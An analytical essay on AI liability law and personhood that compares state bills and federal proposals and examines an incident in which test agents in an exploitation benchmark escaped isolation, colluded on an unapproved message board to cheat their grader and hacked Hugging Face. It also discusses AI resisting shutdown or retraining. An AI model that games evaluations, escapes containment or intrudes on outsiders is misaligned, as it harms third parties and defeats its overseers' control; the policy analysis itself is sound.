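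### What American states have enacted

American legislatures have moved in the opposite direction. Since 2022, lawmakers in 12 states have introduced bills to deny AI legal personhood or consciousness, and four of those states have passed them, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). The table compares those four laws with Ohio's bill, which goes much further.

| State | What the text does to AI | Who pays for harm | Status |
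|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, HB 720 | Forbids granting it personhood | No rule | In force since July 2022 |
| North Dakota, HB 1361 | Leaves it out of the definition of "person" | No rule | Enacted in 2023 |
| Utah, HB 249 | Forbids courts, agencies and the legislature to grant or recognise its personhood | No rule | In force since May 2024 |
| Tennessee, SB 837 | Leaves it out of the definition of "person" | No rule | Enacted in April 2026 |
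| Ohio, HB 469 | Denies it personhood, property, marriage and company office | The owner or user, and the developer for defects | Not enacted by September 2026 |

Only Idaho's and Utah's laws clearly ban AI personhood, although AI Frontiers describes all four enacted laws as bans. Liebman points out that North Dakota's law only defines the word "person" as used in the state's code. Tennessee's does the same. Such a definition would probably not stop either state from passing a separate law that let an AI hold property.

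AI was almost an afterthought in the first of these laws, Idaho's. Its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, was mainly worried about campaigns for the rights of animals and nature, which she said threatened farming and the use of natural resources. Her first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects". Because humans are animals and a company is arguably an inanimate object, she soon replaced it with a version that said "nonhuman animals" and protected companies. When asked, she said nonhuman personhood was not causing problems in Idaho and called her bill "proactive".

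Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) denies legal personhood to AI, along with land, weather and astronomical objects. It defines legal personhood as the "rights and obligations" of a human being or another legal person, so it rules out treating an AI like a company as well as like a human. The statute applies even to the legislature, although a future legislature could presumably repeal it. An animal rights group, the Nonhuman Rights Project, challenged the law in January 2025. A trial court dismissed the case that May without deciding whether the law was constitutional.

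Tennessee's law is the only one that passed in 2026. Its sponsors warned about robot chief executives and chatbots running for office, according to Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Their original bill also defined "life" and "natural person", but the Senate cut it to one sentence about the word "person". It passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2, as FastDemocracy's *HB 849* records.

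Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it stalled in the Senate. The bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI is "a man-made tool" and should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Oklahoma Voice's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) found that bills in Missouri, South Carolina and Washington copy Utah's list of 11 excluded things.

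None of the four enacted laws changes what an injured person can claim. In Idaho, for example, a patient cannot sue a hospital's AI, but could not have done so before 2022 either. The patient can still bring the same claims against the hospital and the developer.

### Ohio's rules on who pays

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* does contain liability rules. Thaddeus Claggett, the Republican who introduced it in September 2025, wants courts to find that a human did wrong and "not some machine that somebody hid behind", as he told News From The States. His bill would declare void "any attempt to hold an AI system liable", and would then divide responsibility among people and companies:

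- The owner or user who "directed or employed" the AI is responsible for any harm it causes, even if someone misused it.
- The developer or manufacturer may be liable if a defect caused the harm, as under product liability.
- Owners must keep proper oversight of any AI that could affect people's welfare, property or safety.
- Owners and developers must report incidents that cause death, serious injury or major property damage.

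Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not excuse anyone from responsibility. This rule is sensible because a developer could attach either label to almost any system.

The bill leaves unclear whether owners are strictly liable and whether developers count as owners. The first rule doesn't mention reasonable care, which suggests strict liability for owners. But the bill also provides that poor supervision "may constitute negligence", and nobody would need to prove negligence if owners were always liable. The bill defines an owner to include anyone who "creates" an AI system, so a developer might be an owner too and lose the protection of the rule about defects.

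Strohacker (2025) notes in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* that the bill defines "emergent properties", meaning behaviour that nobody specifically programmed, but never uses the term. A rule would have been most useful for this kind of unplanned behaviour.

Claggett's bill also covers companies that put their AI in a subsidiary with no money. A victim could hold the parent company liable for violations of the bill only by proving at least one of three things: that someone deliberately underfunded the subsidiary to avoid paying damages, that the corporate structure served to hide or deflect liability, or that the parent directly controlled decisions about the AI while trying to shield itself.

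These liability rules don't depend on the ban on personhood. Ohio could delete the sections on marriage, property and consciousness, and owners would be just as liable. California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, doesn't mention personhood. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* similarly criticizes the bans in general, arguing that forbidding lawsuits against AI does nothing to make companies more accountable.

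### Consciousness and second thoughts

Bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin also declare that AI systems are not sentient. Claggett bases this on the Christian doctrine that only humans bear God's image. Scientists have not settled whether an AI could be conscious. The Regulatory Review cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems will have some inner experience within a decade.

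Consciousness could matter a great deal to whether people owe an AI anything, but it has little to do with whether an AI should pay for damage. Companies pay damages without being conscious, and very young children generally can't be held liable even though they are conscious.

The Regulatory Review proposes that such laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific finding trigger a review. Either would be a simple safeguard against unexpected results like the one in California, where the legal definition of "fish" turned out to cover bumble bees.

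### Would personhood let people escape liability?

Many scholars share Claggett's worry about people hiding behind machines, but not his theology. In *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and the lawyer Thomas Grant accept that a legislature could make an AI a legal person. They argue that it shouldn't, because people would use the AI to shield themselves from liability, and victims would struggle to hold the AI to account.

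They use the International Tin Council as a warning. Governments set up the council to support the price of tin, and it was a legal person separate from them. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the member governments did not have to pay its debts.

Suppose a hospital's AI agent hacks a supplier and does $2 million of damage. The agent is a legal person, and the hospital has put $500,000 into an account for it. If the law makes the agent liable *instead of* the hospital, the supplier recovers $500,000 and loses the other $1.5 million.

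The hospital would also have less reason to be careful. Suppose a security check costs $60,000 and cuts the chance of the break-in from 10% to 5%. The check reduces expected harm by 5% of $2 million, or $100,000, so it is worth doing. But the hospital can lose only the $500,000 in the account, so the check saves it an expected $25,000, and it will skip the check.

A legislature could avoid this by making the agent liable *in addition to* the hospital. The supplier could then recover the full $2 million if the hospital was liable under ordinary rules, and could claim the $500,000 if it wasn't. The $500,000 claim would help the supplier, since a careful hospital might otherwise owe nothing. But the hospital funds the account, so the legislature could get the same result by requiring it to buy $500,000 of insurance. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's argument is therefore very strong against personhood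 that replaces human liability, but weaker against personhood that adds to it, which is mostly unnecessary.

### Giving AI something to lose

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein give a different reason for granting AI rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They consider advanced AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. Because humans can switch off or retrain such a system at any time, it may do best by acting against them first. Humans, expecting this, may do best by switching it off. Both sides would be better off at peace, but neither can trust the other to keep the peace, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

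Salib and Goldstein propose to change AI systems' incentives by letting them make contracts, own property and bring some tort claims. Suppose an AI system could earn $1 million a year by working for customers, or steal $3 million once by hacking one of them. If the law protects its earnings, and it would lose its customers after a theft, ten years of honest work are worth far more than the theft. If its developer takes everything it earns, it has no honest income to lose by stealing.

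The argument doesn't require the AI to be conscious, only to have goals that money or computing power would help it achieve. AI Frontiers suggests that a judge could punish a lawbreaking AI by barring it from using computers. This also answers the objection that dismissal and prison don't deter software, at least for systems that pursue goals of their own.

The incentive only works if the AI is likely enough to be caught, though. If the AI in the example had a 10% chance of being caught, its expected loss from the theft would be $1 million, and the theft would be profitable. Property rights could also help a hostile AI build up wealth and influence, as AI Frontiers warns, though a powerful enough system might manage that without legal rights. These are good reasons to test the idea on a small scale before relying on it for safety.

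The rights Salib and Goldstein propose for AI would create a defendant besides the supplier, with its own money. Damages would come from the AI's earnings, and so ultimately from its customers. A newly released system would have earned nothing. An AI could also leave its savings with one copy of itself and let another copy do the hacking, so the law would have to treat the copies as one person.

### Duties without personhood

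Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and two co-authors argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that the law could impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons. Their main concern is a loyal agent that will break the law for its user. They want developers to design agents that refuse illegal orders, especially in government. A police department's agent, for example, would refuse to search someone's messages without a warrant. Older proposals required programmers to translate laws into code, but current models can read the laws themselves.

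Whether an entity can have duties without being a person depends on the theory of legal personhood. On the traditional view Liebman describes, which dates to John Chipman Gray's 1909 book on the sources of law, a person is anything with legal rights *or* duties, so an AI with a duty not to hack would be a person. But legal systems have imposed duties without granting personhood. American law once punished enslaved people for crimes while generally denying that they were persons, with terrible results.

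The difference could matter in Utah, where a statute forbids courts from recognising an AI as having the "rights and obligations" of a person. A judge would have to decide whether that wording also rules out giving an AI obligations without rights.

The supplier could collect nothing from O'Keefe and his co-authors' agent, because it would own nothing. But giving the agent a legal duty not to break into computers could still help the supplier's claim against the hospital. British lawyers have concluded that a company can't be vicariously liable for an AI because the AI has done no legal wrong. If the agent broke a legal duty, there would be a wrong, and a legislature could make the hospital liable for it. The hospital or its insurer would then pay, as it does when a nurse is careless.

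These duties would have most of their effect before anyone was hurt, because a regulator could bar an agent from operating until its developer had shown that it obeys the law. Showing this requires tests that predict how an agent will behave when it detects no monitoring, and no such test is reliable yet.

### Splitting the bundle

Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and his co-authors argue in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) that an AI need not be classed as either a person or a thing. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies assign to solve practical problems, and they think lawmakers can assign some of these without the rest. An AI that makes contracts might need an identity that a court can penalise, but not a right to vote or marry.

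The legal philosopher Visa Kurki similarly argues that no single right or duty is essential to being a legal person. Infants, for example, can own property and can sue through a guardian, but can't make most contracts. Lawrence Solum, who wrote about AI personhood in 1992, told Kaste that the law could create "limited-purpose legal persons" that sue, own shares and write cheques, and that this "could happen tomorrow if someone wanted it to". But he would not make today's models criminally liable.

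Giving AI only some of the rights and duties of legal personhood would address many of the fears behind the state bans. A legislature worried about one company creating a million digital voters can deny AI the vote and still let people sue it. Utah's statute rules out even that limited status, as would Ohio's bill. The bans are also incomplete, because none of the four enacted laws clearly stops a company from letting software run it. The company would be the legal person, and a victim could sue it and collect whatever it owned. Ohio's bill would close that gap by voiding any appointment of an AI as a director or manager.

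A limited legal status is of little use to the supplier unless it comes with money to pay claims. Some European scholars have looked for a model in Roman slave law, according to Kaste, though the philosopher David Gunkel is uncomfortable with the comparison. A Roman master could let an enslaved person run a business with a fund called a *peculium*. People who dealt with the business could sue the master, generally up to the value of the fund. An AI version would require whoever deploys an agent to set aside money for claims against the agent.

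In most cases, the outcome would depend on the size of the fund. With $500,000 set aside, the supplier would be $1.5 million short unless it also had a claim against the hospital. If the law required $2 million for every agent, a large hospital could afford it but a small clinic might not be able to, and insurers would probably cover both. An agent that had copied itself onto stolen servers would have no fund, because nobody would have deployed it there.

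## Does any category fit a system that acts on its own?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI told them to, and Hugging Face had no part in the test. The agents ran mostly on models that OpenAI had not released. The attack is a good test of the five framings because liability law often starts from a person who chose to do harm or from a sale, and the attack involved neither.

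### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone on practice targets in an isolated environment. Because the test measured hacking ability, OpenAI had left off safeguards that normally limit hacking, so the isolation was the main protection for everyone outside the test.

On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that used several models. About 1,200 found a way to communicate on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack. The counts come from METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The programmer Simon Willison called the size of the group the biggest revelation in METR's report. Redwood Research, an AI safety group that helped investigate, attributed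 only about 5% of the activity to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model.

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face in order to cheat. Much of the message board activity involved tricking the software that graded their answers, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, and the attack grew out of attempts to learn how that software worked. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July.

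Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days in total at OpenAI, which gave them about $400,000 in computing credits but did not pay them. Their counts are probably reliable. But the investigation would be little help to a court in judging fault, because the agreement with OpenAI limited it to the agents' behaviour, which left out what OpenAI's managers knew beforehand, and almost all the data came from one week in July.

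That question matters because there had been warnings. OpenAI's technical report describes agents communicating in unexpected ways through an internal system in May. In early July, agents compromised the same system and caused an outage.

Other developers have had similar incidents. Google revealed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during testing in May, and Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*.

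### Five questions for each framing

Suppose Hugging Face sues OpenAI for the cost of investigating the attack and repairing its systems. The table shows the answers to five questions for each framing, and for making the AI a legal person. The best answers for Hugging Face are "no" in the column on intent and "yes" in all the others.

| AI treated as | Is there a defendant able to pay? | Must a human have intended the act? | Does the rule reach unreleased systems? | Does it protect a stranger? | Is the duty on whoever could have prevented the harm? |
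|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Yes, OpenAI as user | No | Yes | Partly | Yes here, often not elsewhere |
| Product | Yes, OpenAI as maker | No | Probably not | Partly | Yes |
| Agent | Yes, OpenAI as principal | No, but the principal must usually have authorised it | Yes | Hardly | Partly |
| Employee | Yes, OpenAI as employer | No, but the "employee" must have done wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weapon | Yes, but it pays the government | Usually not | Yes | Not with compensation | Yes |
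| Legal person | No | No | Unclear | Only on paper | No |

The tool framing fits surprisingly well. Hugging Face would sue for negligence, which requires no sale or contract, and it would not have to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. But American courts often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses caused by negligence. For example, if a ship's crew carelessly damages a bridge, the ship's owner usually owes nothing to shops that lose customers while the bridge is closed. Hugging Face would therefore try to show that the agents had damaged its property, but courts disagree about when interference with data counts as property damage.

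The tool framing also works well here because OpenAI both built and launched the agents. If a bank had bought the same agents and they had escaped from its network, the framing would make the bank the main defendant, although only OpenAI could retrain the models. Pearson (2026), in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, would go to the other extreme and shield AI's end users from negligence claims because models are so complex and unpredictable. That seems fair for someone whose personal assistant software misbehaves. Shielding the bank would be a mistake, because it can decide what its agents have access to and would have less reason to be careful if it were protected from claims.

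Product liability doesn't help Hugging Face because OpenAI had not sold the models. Under the AI LEAD Act, OpenAI could still be a deployer, because the definition in the text that the Senate Judiciary Committee published includes a developer that uses its own system. But a deployer is liable only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it, and the bill apparently doesn't let companies sue.

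Treating the software as a legal agent would not help Hugging Face much, because the agent's duties protect someone else. Senator Mark Warner cited the Hugging Face attack when he introduced the AI AGENT Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Yet the bill gives agents "a duty of loyalty to their user", in the words of a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), and in the July test the user was OpenAI. An agent could be loyal to its user and still break into a stranger's computers on the user's behalf. Ordinary agency law would not help much either, because OpenAI had authorised attacks only on practice targets.

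Employer liability would spare Hugging Face from having to prove that OpenAI was careless. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a tort, and software has no legal duties to breach. A court could instead ask whether a person who did what the agents did would have committed a tort. In this case the answer would be easy, since a person who broke into Hugging Face would clearly have done wrong. The institute worries, however, that routinely treating agents as if they were people may hide important differences between humans and AI.

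OpenAI would then argue that the agents were acting outside the scope of their employment, because they were trying to fool the grader, which defeated the purpose of the test. On this argument, they were like a trainee pilot who breaks into an examiner's office to steal the answers and is not serving the airline by doing so. Hugging Face could reply that OpenAI had told the agents to get high scores and that they were pursuing that goal. The outcome would depend on how a judge described the agents' purpose, since their behaviour fits both descriptions.

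The weapon framing leads to rules that could have prevented the attack, such as a licence for testing models that can hack. It also handles the lack of human intent better than most other framings. According to Carrier Management (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as a risky action that the developer did not intend. The absence of intent is therefore a reason for the government to intervene. But the bill's penalties go to the government, and Hugging Face would still have to pay for its own repairs.

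Legal personhood works worst of the categories. Hugging Face could sue 700 agents but collect no damages, because the agents own nothing. Making the agents liable instead of OpenAI would also give the company less reason to improve its tests.

### The intent problem

The Trump administration wants to rely mainly on existing liability law. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told Congress in September that AI's creators should be "liable for what they build and generate". He and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, have argued that liability works better than new rules. On 9 October the administration's AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but it did not specify the consequences if they don't. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that legal experts doubt existing law is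 strong enough.

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Its central offence is to *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Its offences covering damage also require knowledge or intent, such as knowingly sending harmful code or intentionally entering the computer.

An early case under the Act also concerned software that got out of control. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He expected it to spread without disrupting anything, but it copied itself far too often and crashed machines across the country. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld his conviction, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he intended to enter the computers without permission, but not that he intended to damage them.

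Unlike Morris, OpenAI's engineers did not intend the agents to enter Hugging Face's computers. A court can't convict the agents because they are not people, and a company's criminal intent normally has to come from its employees. If an employee had watched the agents enter and let them continue, prosecutors might have a case based on that decision, but they would have none if nobody noticed.

Ted Lieu, the congressman behind the kill switch bill, wrote in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) that OpenAI's models went unchecked on the internet for four days, and that if a human had done the same thing, "it would be a felony".

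Some victims can also sue under the Act, but only if the defendant violated it, so they must prove intent too. The Act also expressly rules out claims for the negligent design of software. Hugging Face therefore can't use the hacking law for its most natural complaint, that OpenAI designed its agents or its test carelessly. It would have to sue under state negligence law.

The law professor Gabriel Weil warns that if an AI agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it, nobody might be responsible under existing law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Weil is right about criminal law and about developers that took reasonable care, but he is too pessimistic about developers that ignored clear warnings, because a victim could sue them for negligence.

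### Paul Ohm's recommendations

Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor who testified to Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September, was more optimistic about existing civil law. According to Roll Call, he called the common law "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations and suggested that AI companies could be held accountable through state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power to punish unfair and deceptive practices. He also saw a role for criminal law, but warned that the need to prove intent could limit it because legislators wrote that standard for human offenders.

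Ohm told the senators that the Hugging Face attack was "a concrete example of what many have long anticipated". His recommendations, as LaCasse describes them, included two changes to liability:

- Congress could amend the hacking law so that people can sue AI developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack.
- Developers and deployers would be strictly liable for deaths and serious physical injuries from such attacks.

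His strict liability rule would not have helped Hugging Face, which lost time, money and data security. It would cover the patients in Hawley's example of an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room, but the hospital would need another claim for its lost income. Limiting the rule to physical injury is defensible, because physical injuries are the most serious harms and are easier to measure than the cost of a data breach. But most cyberattacks injure nobody, so the right to sue under the hacking law would matter more in practice. Its value would depend on whether Congress removed the need to prove intent.

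### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose objective standards as a general answer to the intent problem. Negligence law already uses such standards, and so does much of contract law, where courts usually ask what a party's words would have meant to a reasonable listener, regardless of what the party privately meant.

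Defamation is one example. A public figure who sues over a false statement generally has to prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the truth. A chatbot arguably doesn't know anything, so if courts applied this rule to the chatbot, the company behind it might never lose such a case. It makes more sense to ask whether the company took reasonable steps to stop its chatbot from inventing accusations.

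One way a court could apply the idea to the Hugging Face attack is to compare the agents with a reasonable person. Companies hire human testers to attack practice systems, and a reasonable tester does not break into a real company to find the answers. The agents fell short of that standard, so OpenAI would be liable however good its precautions were.

Alternatively, the court could compare *OpenAI* with a reasonable developer. Hugging Face would then have to show that OpenAI should have isolated the agents better or postponed the test after the outage. OpenAI would owe no damages if it had taken every sensible precaution.

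Comparing the agents with a person is better for victims, and it gives OpenAI a reason to find precautions that nobody else has thought of. But it works only where there is a human standard, and there is none for coordinating with 699 copies of oneself. Comparing OpenAI with other developers avoids that difficulty, but the victim needs evidence from inside the company. Ayres and Balkin's approach removes the need to prove what the software intended, but legislators still have to decide how much risk the company should bear when it has been careful.

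### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Murphy have tried to write a rule for such cases, the AI Agent Accountability Act. The journalist Edward Graham reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced it. But Hawley's press release of the same day, carried by Targeted News Service, says they "announced" it, and LaCasse wrote a day later of "plans" to introduce it. They had probably only announced it at that point, in which case the wording could still change before any committee considered it.

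The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes separate tests for the two kinds of company, each with both criminal and civil liability:

- **Operators**, meaning deployers, would be liable if they knew that their agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking.
- **Developers** would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it.

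The bill assigns duties according to what each company did and knew, so it doesn't need to classify an agent as a product or an employee. The federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

OpenAI would clearly meet one part of the developer test. It was running ExploitGym to measure its models' hacking ability, so it could hardly argue that it had no reason to know about that ability. The dispute would be about reasonable precautions. OpenAI could point to the isolated environment and the previously unknown flaw that let the agents out, while Hugging Face could point to the events of May and early July. Launching tens of thousands more agents looks careless if OpenAI's staff knew before 8 July that agents had caused the outage, but OpenAI has a much better defence if they found out only afterwards.

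The operator test is harder to apply, because software can't be reckless in the usual sense of knowingly ignoring a risk. Roll Call describes the plan as liability for reckless *deployment*, which makes more sense. A bank would be reckless if it gave an agent its administrators' passwords after reading that the agent had hacked other customers. But it might escape liability if it never looked into the agent's record, so requiring knowledge can reward companies for not investigating. The developer's "should have known" standard avoids that problem, and Congress could use it for large operators too.

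A harder objection is that the developer test would make carelessness a crime, possibly punishable by prison. Courts have convicted people who intended no harm. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after rats contaminated food in one of its warehouses. But he was fined only $250. Prison for a failure of judgment about a new technology would be much harsher, and prosecutors would have trouble persuading a jury that one executive was at fault for a security flaw nobody had found before. The bill's civil liability provisions seem more useful than its criminal penalties.

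### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act as a discussion draft on 7 October. According to Stanciuc, it would make developers responsible for harm their agents cause, even if the developers took reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue.

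That would greatly simplify Hugging Face's case. It would have to show that OpenAI's agents caused its losses, and OpenAI has already said publicly that its agents carried out the attack. Hugging Face would not have to find out what OpenAI's managers knew in May, or hire experts to explain how a reasonable developer isolates its agents. The main dispute left would be over the amount of damages.

The table puts both bills, and Ohm's proposal for strict liability, through the same questions.

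| Proposal | Is there a defendant able to pay? | Must a human have intended the act? | Does it reach unreleased systems? | Does it protect a stranger? | Is the duty on whoever could have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act, for developers | Yes | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, for operators | Usually | No, but the operator must have known of the danger | Probably | Yes | Only if it knew |
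| CLAIM Act | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes | Mostly |
| Ohm's strict liability | Usually | No | Probably | Only against death or serious injury | Yes |

Hawley and Murphy's bill probably covers unreleased systems because it amends a law about breaking into computers, which applies even if nothing is sold. Whether the CLAIM Act covers them depends on how it defines a developer and an agent. If either definition requires making a model available to the public, the Act wouldn't cover OpenAI's test. Trahan can easily prevent this, since the bill is still a draft.

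The qualifier "mostly" in the CLAIM Act is about deployers. Suppose a company tells a released agent to get a competitor's price list "however you can", and the agent steals it. The developer could have trained the agent to refuse, but the company could also have prevented the theft by not giving that instruction. If only the developer pays, the company has little reason to behave better. A model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would address this by letting courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable. If the competitor lost $10 million, and a court found the developer 40% responsible and the deployer 60%, the competitor could collect the full $10 million from either, and whichever paid could then recover the other's share. Like California's AB 316, the model bill also rules out the defence that an AI "acted on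 its own".

Hawley and Murphy's developer test is better if the main worry is careless companies, and Trahan's is better if the main worry is uncompensated victims. Strict liability has a further advantage for agents like those in the July test, because nobody yet knows which precautions will reliably contain them. A court that asks what a reasonable developer would do may have little to go on except what other developers do, and several of them also failed to contain their own models in 2026.

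### Would strict liability slow AI development?

Opponents of new liability rules argue that the rules would slow American companies. The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" national policy framework under which Congress would avoid open-ended liability that could lead to excessive lawsuits. Under the framework, developers would not be responsible for other people's misuse of their tools. Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, told the September hearing that the country must keep innovating and not fall behind China.

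The argument about cost applies to the Hugging Face attack, but the point about misuse does not, because nobody misused the agents. A developer that has to pay for every intrusion will spend more on containment and insurance, and may run fewer experiments. Supporters see that as the purpose of liability. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) explains that potential damages give companies a financial reason to find risks and build protections before they release a system. Unlike a licence, liability doesn't require a company to get permission first, and a developer pays no damages if its agents don't break into anything.

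Strict liability could discourage safety testing, but only if the law is stricter about testing than about release. OpenAI runs tests like ExploitGym to find out what its models can do before customers use them, and a company might test less if a test can lead to a lawsuit. If the company is also strictly liable for what the model does after release, however, skipping the test saves it no money, because a dangerous ability the test would have found is then more likely to hurt a customer or a stranger. Strict liability for both would push the company to test with fewer agents and better isolation.

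Legal uncertainty is a problem for companies too. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models, or whether users share that responsibility. A start-up that sells agents to hospitals can't easily set a price while that is unclear, whereas a strict rule would at least be predictable.

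### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are harder to fit into these bills. OpenAI could stop its agents in July because they ran on computers that it controlled or could trace back to itself. A developer that publishes its weights can't control the copies in this way. Under strict liability, it might be liable for the harm if a stranger ever turned a powerful model it had published into a hacking agent.

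More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, asked policymakers in a letter not to ban open-weight models. They argued that such models strengthen cyber defences and make AI more transparent, according to 葉. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks open models are more likely to have the opposite effect. 葉 also reports that the British security company Mindgard got Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

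The Future of Life Institute's model bill would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else "substantially and unforeseeably" alters the model. People routinely remove safeguards from open models, so developers can foresee this kind of alteration and would usually remain liable. The AI LEAD Act is more lenient toward developers, who would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification.

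Hawley and Murphy's developer test raises another form of the same issue, because a court would have to decide whether a precaution is reasonable if any user can remove it in an afternoon. A court that says no may in effect make it legally unsafe for anyone to publish a model that is good at hacking. That could be right for the most capable models, but Congress should decide it openly, in a rule about which models companies may publish, rather than leave it to a jury. For weaker models, a negligence rule seems fair. A university that publishes a small model for research should not be liable for a crime that the criminal could have committed as easily without it.

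Liability also does little about foreign developers. A judgment against a Chinese company with no American assets may be worthless, whichever rule the court applies.

### Can anyone insure against it?

Insurers need to estimate how often something will go wrong and how much it will cost. They have little data because there were almost no incidents like the Hugging Face attack before 2026. Still, companies already buy insurance against cyberattacks, and an attack on one company is roughly the kind of loss that insurers know how to cover. An insurer could also ask for better isolation before agreeing to cover a test, much as fire insurers ask for sprinklers.

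The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), another model bill from the Future of Life Institute, would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm by treating their work as an ultra-hazardous activity. One of its findings is that such harm could be greater than any victim, deployer or downstream provider could "absorb or insure". That is a good reason to put liability on the developer, but the developer might not be able to absorb or insure the harm either.

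Suppose a round of testing has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million. If the developer has $20 billion in assets and $1 billion of insurance, it can pay at most $21 billion, so the developer and its insurer together expect to lose only $21 million. A $50 million precaution that removes the risk would be well worth it for society, but the developer would save money by skipping it.

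To deal with this, Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim, when a company causes a small harm in a way that could easily have been a disaster. If the careless test had done $5 million of damage to one company, a court could add the $79 million of expected harm that the developer and its insurer would never have had to pay for. The developer would then have to pay for the risk while it still could. The Hugging Face attack could be that kind of near miss, since the same agents might have broken into a hospital instead.

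The proposal requires courts to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, and two honest experts' estimates could differ by a factor of 100. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example would be nearly 16 times the compensation. Weil's idea would probably need a statute, and perhaps a Supreme Court more willing to allow large punitive awards.

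Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) sorts policy options into three groups. The stick is ordinary tort liability. The carrot is immunity from lawsuits for companies that accept measures such as outside audits and disclosure. The net is no-fault compensation, in which victims claim from a fund without proving that anyone was careless. The United States already compensates people injured by certain vaccines this way, with money from a small tax on each dose.

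Immunity would be the worst of these for Hugging Face, which would have to bear its own losses if OpenAI had passed its audits. But it might make developers more willing to let investigators look at everything. A fund would pay Hugging Face quickly, but if every developer contributed the same amount, careless ones would pay no more than careful ones. The best arrangement for catastrophes is probably strict liability up to an amount that developers must insure, and above that a fund to which developers with worse safety records contribute more.

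### When the tester is a government

In the Hugging Face case, one company was both developer and deployer. These roles are separate when a government body tests a company's model, as the UK AI Security Institute does. Suppose the institute ran such a test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, and the model inserted malicious code into a real software project.

The institute could have prevented the harm by disconnecting the test from the internet, and the developer could have done so by training the model differently. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 would raise the same difficulty as the American hacking law, because it generally requires the offender to know that the access or interference is unauthorised.

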